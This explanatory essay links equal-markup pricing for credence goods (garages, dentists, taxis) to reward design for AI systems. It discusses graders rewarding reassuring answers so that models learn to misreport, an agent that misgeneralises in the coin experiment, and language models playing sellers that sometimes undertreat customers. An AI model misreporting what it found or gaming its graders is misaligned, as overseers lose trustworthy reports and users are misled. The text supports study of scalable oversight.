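# Equal-markup pricing and reward designs that leave an AI system indifferent among answers

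## Why does paying an expert for the treatment give a reason to misdiagnose?

Equal-markup pricing is a rule for paying experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the remedy. Every remedy earns the expert the same profit, so no diagnosis pays better than another. The rule comes from the economics of credence goods, which are goods and services whose seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Car repair is the standard example, and others include medical treatment, computer repair and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city. People who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem, because whoever scores a system's answers may know less about the subject than the system does.

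Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good". It extended an older classification of goods, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with petrol (everybody knows what it is), clothes (a buyer has to look at them first) and wine (a buyer finds out by drinking it). A buyer cannot fully judge a credence good even after using it. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the 1973 paper identified two ingredients. The customer lacks the expertise to judge what service she needs, and it saves money to have one supplier do both the diagnosis and the work. Afterwards she can tell whether the service was enough to solve her problem, but not whether it was necessary.

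Selling diagnosis and repair together matters as much as the customer's ignorance. A mechanic who diagnosed for a fee and sold no repairs would have no sale to steer the customer towards. Separating doctors from pharmacies rests on the same idea, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions it among the existing safeguards. But a mechanic who already has the engine in pieces can usually fix it more cheaply than one who would have to take it apart again, so customers mostly buy diagnosis and repair together.

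### What the customer can see

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking cooler. Either the gasket has worn out, which is the minor fault, or the cooler has, which is the major one. A new cooler fixes either fault, but a new gasket fixes only the minor one. The mechanic finds out which fault it is by looking, while the customer sees only whether the car runs afterwards.

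That leaves room for three kinds of fraud. *Undertreatment* means giving a cheap treatment that does not solve the problem, such as fitting a gasket when the cooler is broken, so that the car leaks again after a few days. *Overtreatment* means giving an expensive treatment when the cheap one would do, such as fitting a new cooler when the car needed a gasket. *Overcharging* means fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste labour and parts, while overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the garage. In the longer run, people who fear overcharging postpone repairs, pay for second opinions or stay away altogether.

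Which of these a customer has to worry about depends on what she can check and what the law requires. Economists call it *verifiability* when she can check which treatment the expert provided, though not whether it was the one she needed. Drivers can get it by following the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot. *Liability* means that the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment.

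Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider how a dishonest garage owner would cheat under different conditions. If the customer pays only when the car runs but cannot see what the garage did, the owner will do the small job and bill for the large one. He has no reason to fit an unneeded cooler, since it costs him more and brings in the same payment. If the old part is left in the boot as proof of the replacement, he can no longer bill for work he didn't do, and the main risk becomes overtreatment, in which he makes repairs the car doesn't need.

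### One pair of prices

Suppose now that the customer can verify the repair and that no liability rule protects her. In this invented example, a new gasket costs the garage 100 and sells for 150, while a new cooler costs it 600 and sells for 800. The *markup*, the price of a treatment minus the expert's cost of providing it, is 50 on the gasket and 200 on the cooler.

| Fault the mechanic finds | Repair he sells | Does the car run? | Garage earns |
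|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Gasket | Yes | 50 |
| Minor | Cooler | Yes | 200 |
| Major | Gasket | No | 50 |
| Major | Cooler | Yes | 200 |

The last column depends only on the repair, not on the fault. A mechanic who cares only about profit therefore sells every customer a cooler and doesn't need to inspect the car. He gets away with it because every customer leaves with a working car, as the third column shows. If 70 cars in 100 have the minor fault, the garage fits 70 unnecessary coolers at an extra cost of 500 each, wasting 35,000.

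The reason to misdiagnose comes from the markup, not the price. Suppose the garage sold the cooler for 620 instead. The cooler would still be by far the more expensive repair, but the garage would make only 20 on it, compared with 50 on a gasket. The same mechanic would then fit gaskets for every driver, including the 30 whose coolers are broken.

The argument holds even if the customer isn't gullible. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model she knows the garage's costs as well as its prices, which they admit is a very strong assumption, so she can work out in advance that the mechanic will recommend a cooler. But she can't tell whether she is one of the 30 who need it, because he would recommend it either way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that making the two markups equal solves the problem.

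Field studies find a good deal of unneeded work. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report on an experiment in which one patient, who needed no dental treatment, visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In undercover visits to car mechanics, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In another study, about 45 per cent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 per cent asked for more than the distance driven justified.

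These counts are weaker evidence about markups than they seem. A dentist who honestly misjudges a tooth is counted the same way as a dishonest one, and the study of car mechanics, as Chiu and Karni note, found too little repair as well as too much. Cases in which the treatment changes with the payment are stronger evidence. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list several from medicine: the share of caesarean births responds to the gap between the fees for caesarean and natural delivery, Japanese doctors' prescriptions respond to the markup on the drug, and American physicians ordered many more MRI scans after they bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. Convenience may explain some of the scans, but it is hard to see how it would explain the prescriptions.

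### A grader in the customer's place

The AI systems here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Part of their training repeats three steps. The system produces many answers. A *grader*, who may be a person, a program or another model, assigns each answer a number, the *reward*. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the system's internal parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

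A program can grade an AI system's answer to a sum or a chess problem by checking the result. Much of what people ask of these systems has no answer key, so developers use people's preferences instead. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, gives the examples of which poem is better and which explanation is clearer.

Now imagine a grader who has ten minutes to judge a summary of a 300-page contract that she has not read. She can see whether the summary is clear and whether it sounds complete. She cannot see that it passes over an awkward clause on page 212. Her position is that of the driver whose car has just started: she has a result that satisfies her, and no means of telling whether it was the one that the facts called for. If she gives better marks to reassuring summaries than to worried ones, and does so whatever the contract contains,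 then training pushes towards reassurance for every contract, much as the garage's prices pushed towards a cooler for every car. (What exactly plays the part of the markup here takes some working out, since a summary has no parts bill.)

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats the two situations as the same problem. Economists call it information asymmetry, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call it scalable oversight. Unlike someone buying a sealed report, the grader can read the answer before she scores it, but the paper also shows why this does not help enough.

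In their example, a forecaster thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A seller of information knows two facts. The first alone would move her to 40 per cent, but both together would move her only to 20, because the second makes the first much weaker evidence. She values information by how much it seems to have improved her forecast, on a logarithmic scale. If the event happens, telling her only the first fact earns log 0.4 − log 0.1, while telling her both earns log 0.2 − log 0.1, which is half as much. Averaged over both outcomes, using her probabilities after reading, the first fact alone is worth about seven times as much as both. So the seller withholds the second fact, and she pays for information that misleads her, even though all of it is true and she read it before paying.

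Economists have begun to call AI a credence good. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that users can observe an AI service's price and speed but often cannot properly observe its reliability, even after using it. That paper is about firms competing for customers, while the concern here is an earlier stage, when a grader's marks help to shape the system.

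### Where the likeness is loose

The mechanic can spend his 200, but nobody pays the AI system. Its reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, normally without the system receiving anything. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022), a forum post on this confusion, replaces the picture of a dog that learns to sit for biscuits with one of a breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. The breeder ends up with dogs that sit on command without ever having given one a biscuit.

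Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, draws a stronger conclusion. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, he argues, the presses strengthen whatever in the robot led to the tidying, so training will probably produce a robot disposed to tidy up rather than to get at the button. He limits the claim to one family of training methods and says he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model that has already learned from text. This is a sizeable gap, because the systems in question are trained that way. A commenter on the essay also objects that developers typically use such training to find behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

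The argument about misdiagnosis holds on either view, though it needs rephrasing. If the owner of a chain of garages keeps the mechanics with the highest takings and dismisses the others, after some years the chain will employ people who diagnose broken coolers far too often, a few of them in good faith. This can happen even if none of the mechanics cares about money. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* restates the worry about AI in a similar way. Graders will sometimes reward behaviour that they would not reward if they knew more, and training then reinforces it, whether or not anything in the system seeks the reward.

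The garage model leaves out the effect of training on a system's dispositions. A price list influences what a mechanic does today but leaves his character more or less unchanged, whereas training shapes the system's dispositions as well as its choices, and those dispositions may differ from the ones the trainer intended. The same post describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent in a simple video game for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Similarly, a reward that favours reassuring summaries could leave the system with a tendency to reassure, even in tasks that no grader ever scored.

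In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson find another mismatch between economic models of delegated work and AI. They searched the literature and questioned several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the party delegating the task reasons less well than the party doing it. As in most such models, the customer in the garage model reasons faultlessly. She knows nothing about cars, but she can foresee from the price list what the mechanic will do. A human grader, however, may never notice which answers her own marks favour.

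Carlier and Davidson are less concerned about the missing wage. They suggest that another resource, such as computing power, could replace it in the models. That may be right for an AI agent that gathers resources for its own use, but it fits poorly with a system whose parameters the trainer adjusts after each batch of answers. The chain of garages is a better analogy for such systems.

Nobody, then, can copy the garage's price list directly into a training run, but its purpose may still carry over. A customer is safer when prices give the mechanic nothing to gain by naming the wrong fault. An AI system *misreports* when its answer differs from what it has found or believes. The corresponding question is whether the people who train it can set the reward so that it gains nothing by misreporting.

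## Why do equal markups remove that reason?

The proof is short and depends largely on how the customer behaves. She reads a garage's price list before she hands over her car, works out from it what the mechanic will do, and stays away if she doesn't like the answer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer model this as a small game and state the result as Lemma 1.

### The game

As in the example of the leaking cooler, the car has either a minor or a major fault, and the chance of a major one is *h*. The cheap treatment costs the expert c₁ and the expensive one c₂. A working car is worth *v* to the customer, and a broken one is worth nothing. Each visit to an expert costs her *d* in time and fees. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that *v* is larger than c₂ + *d*, so even a major fault is worth repairing.

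Each expert first posts a price for the cheap treatment, p₁, and one for the expensive treatment, p₂, and cannot change them later. The customer sees the prices and either picks an expert or stays at home. The expert she picks examines the car, learns which fault it has and sells her one of the two treatments. The treatment is verifiable, but the expert is not liable for the result. Everybody knows *h*, *v* and the costs.

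An expert is *indifferent* when both treatments pay him the same. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *tie-breaking assumption* is that an indifferent expert provides the treatment the customer needs, and that everybody knows he will.

They then look for subgame-perfect equilibria. These are sets of plans, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing his own plan at any stage of the game, including stages that play never reaches. According to Lemma 1, in every such equilibrium the experts post equal-markup prices and every customer gets the treatment she needs. This holds whether the town has one garage or twenty.

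The following example uses numbers from a later laboratory experiment on the game by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The cheap treatment costs 2 and the expensive one 6, a working car is worth 10, the two faults are equally likely, and visiting an expert costs nothing.

### What the expert does under each price list

The game is easiest to solve from the end, when the car is on the ramp and the prices affect only the mechanic's decision. He earns p₁ − c₁ on the cheap treatment and p₂ − c₂ on the expensive one, whatever fault he has found. There are therefore three kinds of price list.

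| Price list | What the expert sells | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment list (larger markup on the expensive treatment) | Always the expensive treatment | v − d − p₂ |
| Undertreatment list (larger markup on the cheap treatment) | Always the cheap treatment | (1 − h)v − d − p₁ |
| Equal markups | The treatment she needs | v − d − p₁ − h(c₂ − c₁) |

The formula for equal markups looks different from the others because the customer doesn't know in advance which price she will pay. She always pays p₁, and if the fault is major, she also pays the difference between the prices. When the markups are equal, that difference equals the difference in costs.

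Prices of 3 and 7 give a markup of 1 on both treatments. If the expert is honest, the customer gets a car worth 10 and pays 3 or 7 with equal chance, so she is left with 5 on average. If he sold everybody the expensive treatment at 7, she would be left with 3. If he sold everybody the cheap one at 3, she would be left with 2 on average, because half the cars would still be broken. The expert earns 1 per customer in all three cases, so his profit doesn't depend on which treatment he sells.

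The markups must be exactly equal. If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 6.99, the cheap treatment earns a little more, so every customer gets it and gains 2 on average. At 7.00 the average gain rises to 5. At 7.01 every customer gets the expensive treatment and the gain drops to 2.99. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show this in a graph where the good outcome is a single point above two lines.

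### Why a garage would choose such prices

Equal markups permit honesty, but that doesn't yet explain why a garage out for profit would post them when it could post a list with a high margin on coolers and sell as many as it can.

Customers see the price list first and will pay only what the treatment they expect is worth to them. A monopolist can raise his prices until customers are indifferent between coming and staying at home. He can then earn at most v − d − c₂ per customer with an overtreatment list, (1 − h)v − d − c₁ with an undertreatment list, and v − d − c₁ − h(c₂ − c₁) with equal markups.

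Equal markups earn the monopolist (1 − h)(c₂ − c₁) more than the overtreatment list, which is what the unneeded expensive treatments would have cost. They earn him h(v − (c₂ − c₁)) more than the undertreatment list, which is the value of repairing the cars that would have stayed broken, minus the saving on parts and labour. Both amounts are positive. Since the monopolist takes everything the customer would otherwise gain, he also bears every loss from a wrong treatment, so he does best by posting prices under which customers can trust him.

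In the laboratory version, seller and customer each get 1.6 if they don't trade, and prices must be whole numbers. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter work out the highest prices that customers would accept.

| Price list | Highest acceptable price | Customer's average gain | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal markups | 6 for the cheap treatment, 10 for the expensive one | 2 | 4 |
| Overtreatment list | 8 for the expensive treatment | 2 | 2 |
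| Undertreatment list | 3 for the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 |

The customer ends up with the same 2 in every row, and the whole benefit of correct treatment goes to the seller.

Without the outside payment of 1.6, the monopolist's markup would rise to 6 and his prices to 8 and 12. A driver with a major fault would then pay 12 for a repair worth 10 to her, because she agreed to the treatment before the diagnosis, when the average price of 10 looked just acceptable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue later in their paper that customers needn't commit before the diagnosis if treatment is verifiable, because prices close to cost give nobody a reason to seek a second opinion. That argument works for competing garages but seems not to work for this monopolist, whose customers would leave when they heard the price of 12.

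A garage with rivals cannot always charge as much as customers are willing to pay, so competition needs a separate argument. Suppose one garage attracts customers with an overtreatment list on which the expensive treatment is priced at 7. Each customer gains 3 and the garage makes 1 per customer. If it switched to equal-markup prices of 5 and 9, customers would still pay 7 on average and gain 3, but the garage would make 3 per customer because it would no longer waste expensive treatments on minor faults. Similarly, if a garage uses an undertreatment list and sells everybody the cheap treatment at 3, customers gain 2 on average and the garage makes 1 per customer. With equal-markup prices of 6 and 10, customers would still gain 2 on average, but the garage would make 4 per customer.

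So in equilibrium no garage can keep its customers with unequal markups, because it could always switch to a better price list. Garages with equal markups undercut one another until the markup is zero and the prices are 2 and 6. The predicted prices for the laboratory are slightly higher, because sellers there could post only whole numbers and could each serve several customers. Each seller is predicted to post 3 and 7 about 84 per cent of the time and 4 and 8 otherwise.

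The mechanic is therefore honest and provides the correct treatment with or without competition. Competition only affects who receives the gains from trade. A monopolist keeps them all, while competing garages pass them on to customers.

### Pay that depends only on the report

The part of this argument about the expert applies beyond cars and prices to anyone who learns something privately and gets paid for what he reports, as long as the truth never comes out.

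Suppose the expert finds one of several possible truths and then names one of them. Naming *r* pays him t(r) and costs him k(r), so he keeps u(r) = t(r) − k(r). For any two possible truths A and B, honesty is a best choice when he finds A only if u(A) is at least u(B), and when he finds B only if u(B) is at least u(A). Both conditions hold only if u(A) = u(B), so every report must leave him with the same amount.

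Conversely, if every report leaves the expert with the same amount, an honest report is as good for him as any other, but never better. As long as his pay depends only on what he reports, no set of payments can make him strictly prefer the truth in every case, because any extra reward for saying "major" when the fault is major also rewards him for saying it when the fault is minor.

In the garage, the mechanic makes a report by selling a treatment, and each treatment has its own cost, so equal pay net of cost means equal markups. With liability but no verifiability, the mechanic can cheat only by misstating the treatment on the bill. Writing "cooler" on the bill costs no more than writing "gasket", so equal pay net of cost then means a single price for both, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove. They suggest this as one reason some American health plans charge each member a fixed sum regardless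 of treatment.

To make honesty strictly better, the payoff has to depend on the truth. Adding liability to verifiability is enough in half the cases, because it rules out undertreatment. A somewhat larger markup on the cheap treatment then makes overtreatment less profitable than honesty. The fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride works in roughly this way, because a driver who takes the short route can collect the next fixed charge sooner. If the truth eventually comes out, payment can depend on it directly through a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what happens. Constant pay is the limiting case in which the formula ignores what happens.

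### The tie-breaking assumption

Equal markups remove the mechanic's reason to misdiagnose but give no reason to diagnose correctly. In the proof of Lemma 1, Dulleck and Kerschbamer write that the expert is indifferent between the treatments and "therefore, behaves honestly", but the step from indifference to honesty depends entirely on their tie-breaking assumption.

They defend the assumption in a footnote. If providing the wrong treatment made the expert feel slightly guilty, but not enough to outweigh a difference in profit, the results would be much the same without any assumption about ties.

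Guilt also allows the two markups to differ. If the guilt is worth *g* in money, honesty about A requires only that u(A) be at least u(B) − *g*, and honesty about B that u(B) be at least u(A) − *g*. The markups can therefore differ by up to *g*. If the mechanic would give up 0.10 to avoid cheating a customer, and the cheap treatment sells for 3, the garage can charge anything between 6.90 and 7.10 for the expensive one, so the dot on the graph becomes a short line. At any price strictly inside that range, he prefers to be honest.

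Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that without guilt, or an assumption in its place, there are other equilibria in which customers believe that experts with equal markups deliberately mistreat them. Such a belief can hold up with the laboratory numbers. If customers expect any monopolist with equal markups to fit the cheap part in every car, they will refuse prices of 6 and 10 and accept equal markups only at 3 and 7, which earn him 1. He does better by charging 3 and 8. The expensive treatment then has the larger markup, so everybody gets it, each customer gains 2, and he makes 2.

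Nobody in that market is making a mistake. If the monopolist posted equal markups, fitting the cheap part every time would cost him nothing, so his self-interest gives customers no reason to expect anything else. Half of them get an expensive treatment they don't need, and the monopolist makes 2 when he could have made 4.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer call such equilibria implausible, again because of guilt. This is a good answer to a belief in *deliberate* mistreatment, since at equal markups even slight guilt makes honesty the better choice. It works less well against other slight motives. A mechanic may enjoy replacing coolers, or want to get home by five. If such a preference is worth 0.20 to him and avoiding guilt is worth 0.10, he will follow the preference. One can reply that anything he likes or dislikes about a job belongs in its cost and that the prices should allow for it, but then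 customers would have to know his preferences. The proof cannot show whether people in this position do favour the customer, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Costs that only the expert knows

Lemma 1 requires verifiability. Without verifiability or liability, the mechanic could spend 2 on the cheap treatment and bill 7 for the expensive one, so equal posted markups would not stop him from cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that experts then always provide the cheap treatment at the expensive price. In the laboratory example, a monopolist would have no customers. They would pay at most 3 for an even chance of a working car, so he would earn at most 1, less than the 1.6 he can get by staying idle.

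The lemma also requires that all customers face the same odds, value a working car equally, and commit to treatment once diagnosed. The expert must also diagnose the problem properly, which the model assumes he does.

The assumption about costs is harder to accept. Customers have to know them closely because, as the graph shows, a price that is slightly off leads to the same wrong treatment as one that is far off. Li and Ouyang (2016), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, point out that if costs differ between experts and customers cannot see the difference, prices that equalise one expert's markups leave another's unequal. For example, two mechanics might both charge 3 for the cheap job and 7 for the expensive one, and make 1 on the cheap job. A skilled mechanic who can do the expensive job for 5 makes 2 on it, so he overtreats everybody. A clumsy one who needs 6.50 makes only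 0.50 on it, so he undertreats everybody.

The prices experts choose may not reveal their costs. Li and Ouyang study a monopolist who is liable for the result and whose costs for the expensive treatment may be high or low. They find no equilibrium in which the two types post different price lists. When customers think high costs are likely, a low-cost expert overtreats every minor fault. When they think low costs are likely, he diagnoses honestly, but only because customers sometimes refuse the expensive treatment when he recommends it, which leaves some major faults unrepaired. Hilger (2016), in *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, extended Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model to costs that customers do not observe and found that mistreatment is then guaranteed in a wide range of markets.

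The cost must also depend only on the treatment. Suppose that the expensive treatment costs 6 when the fault is major but 5 when it is minor, perhaps because a sound cooler comes out more easily than a corroded one. The two prices may then differ by at most 3 if the mechanic is not to overtreat, but must differ by at least 4 if he is not to undertreat, so no price list prevents both. If the expensive treatment cost more when the fault was minor, a range of prices would keep him honest. Guilt is a special case of a cost that depends on the fault, since it arises only when the treatment doesn't fit the fault.

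### Experts who are short of time

For many experts, a job mainly uses up time, and the value of that time depends on whether other customers are waiting. Emons (1997) models this in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. Each expert has a fixed number of hours to divide between diagnosis and repair, and charges separately for the two. An expert who has entered the trade cannot sell those hours elsewhere. The work is verifiable, and Emons too assumes that an indifferent expert is honest.

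In an invented example, an expert with a queue of cars charges 40 for a one-hour diagnosis, and a repair takes him three hours. If a repair sells for 150, it earns him 50 an hour, so he will repair every car he opens, broken or not. If it sells for 90, it earns him 30 an hour, so he will leave a faulty car unrepaired and diagnose the next one. The two activities earn the same per hour only if a repair sells for 120. Emons calls these *equal compensation prices* and relates them to the "equal compensation principle" for employment contracts, under which a worker with several tasks must earn the same at the margin from each, or he will neglect the one that pays less.

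Without a queue, an expert with just enough customers to fill his day will be honest even if repair pays less than diagnosis, since he has no other car to diagnose and may as well do the repairs that are needed. But an expert with too few customers is honest only if repair is free, because he has spare hours and would profit from filling them with needless work at any positive price. As Emons acknowledges, Darby and Karni had already noticed that sellers oversell when nobody is waiting, though they did not consider how prices affect this.

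When the model has more experts than customers need, competition makes repair free, because experts undercut one another down to marginal cost, which is zero since their hours are already paid for. When there are too few experts, they charge the highest equal compensation prices that customers will accept. Customers get honest service in both cases. Dulleck and Kerschbamer regard this as their own lemma with the costs measured differently. The cost of a repair is what the same hours could have earned on another car, which is a lot when there is a queue and zero otherwise.

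The honest outcome in Emons's model is less secure than it looks. Real garages charge for repairs even when their mechanics are idle, and under Emons's own condition, any price above zero leads to needless repairs on quiet days. He also assumes a continuum of customers, which makes the share of bad cars predictable. With a finite number, he explains, an expert would discover by the end of the day that he had too much time or too little, and would start to cheat.

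*Credence goods monopolists* (Emons, 2001) models a single expert who chooses how many hours of capacity to install, and varies whether customers can observe that capacity and whether they can verify his work. The expert is honest in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where customers can observe neither, no trade takes place. When customers can observe only the capacity, he installs just enough to treat everybody correctly. Customers can then trust him without checking his work, because the hours have no other use.

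Dulleck and Kerschbamer find signs of equal markups in actual markets. Insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins on all their products, often with a fixed fee. Many car repairers set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate, which, they suggest, "might be interpreted as evidence for uniform margins". This seems fair for the brokers and travel agents, but an hourly rate equalises what the garage earns per hour, not per job. If the rate is 20 above the mechanic's wage, a six-hour repair brings in 120 and a one-hour repair 20. When other cars are waiting, the longer job earns the garage no more overall, because the mechanic could do six one-hour repairs in the same time. But if the mechanic would otherwise be idle, the longer job earns the garage 100 more.

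## Do experts who are held indifferent act in the customer's interest?

In the one experiment that sorted human sellers by how they behaved at equal markups, about half gave every customer the right treatment. The others gave some customers the wrong treatment, even though it earned them nothing extra. Language models playing the seller have ranged from nearly always honest to always undertreating, depending largely on one sentence in their instructions about whose payoff counts.

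### Sellers who set their own prices

The laboratory game from the last section is part of a large experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which 936 students played the market for money under 16 sets of rules. One set matches the conditions of Lemma 1, with verifiability but no liability. Under those rules, 44 sellers and 44 customers traded for 16 rounds, and a computer reshuffled the pairs after each round so that no seller could earn a reputation. Each seller faced one customer at a time, like the monopolist in the last section, so theory again predicts prices of 6 and 10.

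Sellers posted equal markups in only about 4 per cent of cases, while about 95 per cent of the price lists had a larger markup on the cheap treatment. The most common list, with 38 per cent, charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Sellers seem to have chosen it because it is fair. If the seller treats everybody correctly, both sides earn 4 from a minor fault and 2 from a major one. But the seller earns 2 more from the cheap treatment whatever fault he finds, and only 16 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment every time.

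Of the customers who bought and had a major fault, 60 per cent got the cheap treatment. Seventeen of the 44 sellers provided only that treatment. Customers turned down half of the offers. They earned an average of 1.06 per round, but would have earned 1.6 by turning down every offer. In a version without verifiability, where theory predicts no trade, customers bought 45 per cent of the time and sellers undertreated 53 per cent of those with a major fault. The two versions did not differ significantly, so letting customers check the treatment did not measurably help them.

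Most of this evidence is about unequal markups, though. At prices of 6 and 8, a seller who cares only about money undertreats every time, so the problem was the prices these sellers chose. Given those prices, they behaved somewhat better than theory predicts. It is hard to tell how they behaved at equal markups (prices of 4 and 8), because they posted those prices only 17 times out of 704, which led to 15 sales. In those sales, all seven customers with a major fault got the expensive treatment, but so did three of the eight with a minor one.

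Customers also need a lot of trust to accept the prices that theory predicts. At 6 and 10, a customer gains 2 on average if the seller is honest, only 0.4 more than she gets by staying out. If he undertreats her, she pays 6 for a car that still doesn't run. She is therefore worse off on average than if she had stayed out when the seller undertreats as few as 14 per cent of major faults. This may be one reason why sellers avoided such prices. It can't be the whole explanation, because customers accepted half of all offers, nearly all of them at prices that rewarded undertreatment, so they evidently weren't weighing this risk carefully.

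### A test at prices of 4 and 8

In *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck wanted to see enough decisions at equal markups, so they had a computer draw the prices in every round instead of letting sellers set them. They recruited 64 new sellers and 64 new customers. The expensive treatment always sold for 8, and the cheap one for 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. A second version left out the price of 3.

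At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, so his choice affects only the customer's payoff. If she has a minor fault, the cheap treatment leaves her with 6 and the expensive one with 2. If she has a major fault, the expensive treatment leaves her with 2 and the cheap one with a loss of 4. The expensive treatment therefore gives them 2 each, whichever fault she has. Sellers with different attitudes towards the customer will make different pairs of choices, one for each fault.

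| Type of seller | Minor fault | Major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-loving: likes the customer to gain | Cheap (she gets 6, not 2) | Expensive (she gets 2, not −4) |
| Inequality-averse: likes equal payoffs | Expensive (both get 2) | Expensive (both get 2) |
| Spiteful: likes the customer to lose | Expensive (she gets 2, not 6) | Cheap (she gets −4, not 2) |
| Inequality-loving: likes unequal payoffs | Cheap (she gets 6, he gets 2) | Cheap (she gets −4, he gets 2) |
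| Selfish: cares only about his own payoff | Either | Either |

Other equal-markup prices would not separate the types so well. At 6 and 10, the seller always earns 4. A customer with a minor fault gets 4 from the cheap treatment and nothing from the expensive one, so an inequality-averse seller would choose the cheap one, just as an efficiency-loving seller would. At 3 and 7, the prices to which competition should push the market, the seller would earn 1, while the customer would get 7 from a correct cheap treatment or 3 from an unneeded expensive one. An inequality-averse seller would therefore again be inclined to overtreat. The overtreatment that Kerschbamer and colleagues found at 4 and 8 doesn't carry over to every pair of equal-markup prices, but sellers who dislike earning less than their customers should overtreat most where competition has lowered prices.

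The other price lists show how much a seller will give up to act on his attitude. For example, at prices of 5 and 8, the cheap treatment earns him 3 and the expensive one earns him 2. A seller who still provides the expensive treatment for a major fault gives up 1 to save the customer from losing 5.

Kerschbamer and colleagues report the following rates for the last ten rounds. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from the version with five price lists and the second from the version with four. The last column shows the average gain, calculated from those rates, for a customer equally likely to have either fault.

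| Prices | Seller's markups | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 5% | 91% | 2.1 |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 10%, 24% | 33%, 53% | 3.0, 2.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 3 and 2 | 74%, 78% | 0%, 10% | 0.9, 0.6 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 88%, 76% | 8%, 0% | −0.6, −0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 5 and 2 | 82%, 64% | 0%, 0% | −1.2, −0.4 |

The results support much of the theory. Raising the cheap treatment's price from 4 to 5, which gives the seller 1 more for it, increased undertreatment from 10 and 24 per cent to 74 and 78 per cent. Lowering it to 3 led sellers to give nearly every customer with a minor fault the expensive treatment. The equal-markup list, 4 and 8, was also the best of these price lists for the customer. That list and 3 and 8 were the only ones that gave her more than the 1.6 she would have got by staying out. At 6 and 8, the sellers' favourite,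 she lost money on average.

But at 4 and 8 the tie-breaking assumption predicts zeros in both columns, and neither version came close to that. The sellers weren't simply tossing coins, which would have produced about 50 per cent of each kind of mistreatment. They mostly avoided undertreatment, which costs the customer 6 and leaves her with a loss. They were much readier to overtreat, which costs her 4 and leaves the two of them even. (The differences between the two versions at these prices are not statistically significant, so 10 and 24 per cent may well be two readings of the same rate.)

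### Thirteen sellers out of 53

Kerschbamer and colleagues then classified each seller individually. After allowing four rounds for learning, they left out eight sellers whose later choices were inconsistent, such as giving the cheaper treatment at a low price but not at a higher one, and three more who had treated too few customers. Only 13 of the remaining 53 fitted the standard assumption that a seller chooses the more profitable option when the markups differ and serves the customer's interest when the markups are equal.

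That number understates how well equal markups work. Another 13 sellers also treated everybody correctly at 4 and 8, and they gave the right treatment even at prices where it cost them money. They broke the standard assumption by being more honest than it requires, which doesn't harm customers. So 26 of the 53 did what equal-markup pricing needs an expert to do.

Of the other 27 sellers, 13 were inequality-averse, and ten of those gave up money to avoid an unequal result. Three were spiteful and two inequality-loving, but only at equal markups, where it cost them nothing. The remaining nine chose whatever earned them the most and fitted none of the other types.

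Some of the odd choices were probably mistakes. A seller could be counted after treating just one customer with each kind of fault at 4 and 8, so a careless click or two might get an honest seller classified as spiteful. The larger groups are harder to explain as mistakes. Sellers who gave up money for efficiency or equality earned an average of 2.37 and 2.22 per sale, respectively, compared with 2.48 for everybody else. The sellers who gave up money all behaved consistently from the first round, while the selfish sellers needed a few rounds to settle down.

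The efficiency-loving sellers stay honest over a range of prices, like the guilt-prone expert in the last section. A spiteful seller always gives the wrong treatment over a range of prices, and Kerschbamer and colleagues point out that no price list would make him honest. They recommend making experts liable for results where possible. Where it isn't, they suggest choosing experts partly for their attitude to customers, for instance by looking for a record of volunteer work in health care applicants.

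### Language models as sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, the rules of the game and asked it to play. Four copies competed to sell to four others in a single round, with the same costs and values as in the student experiment. Each seller posted two prices and decided how it would treat each of the four customers if they came, so its choices were recorded even when no customer came.

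The sellers' instructions differed only in the sentence about their objective. Some sellers were told that their only objective was to maximise their own payoff, some that it was to maximise the total payoff of seller and customer, and some that they cared only about fairness between the two. The rest were given no objective. Erlei ran 40 markets for each of these four versions under each set of rules.

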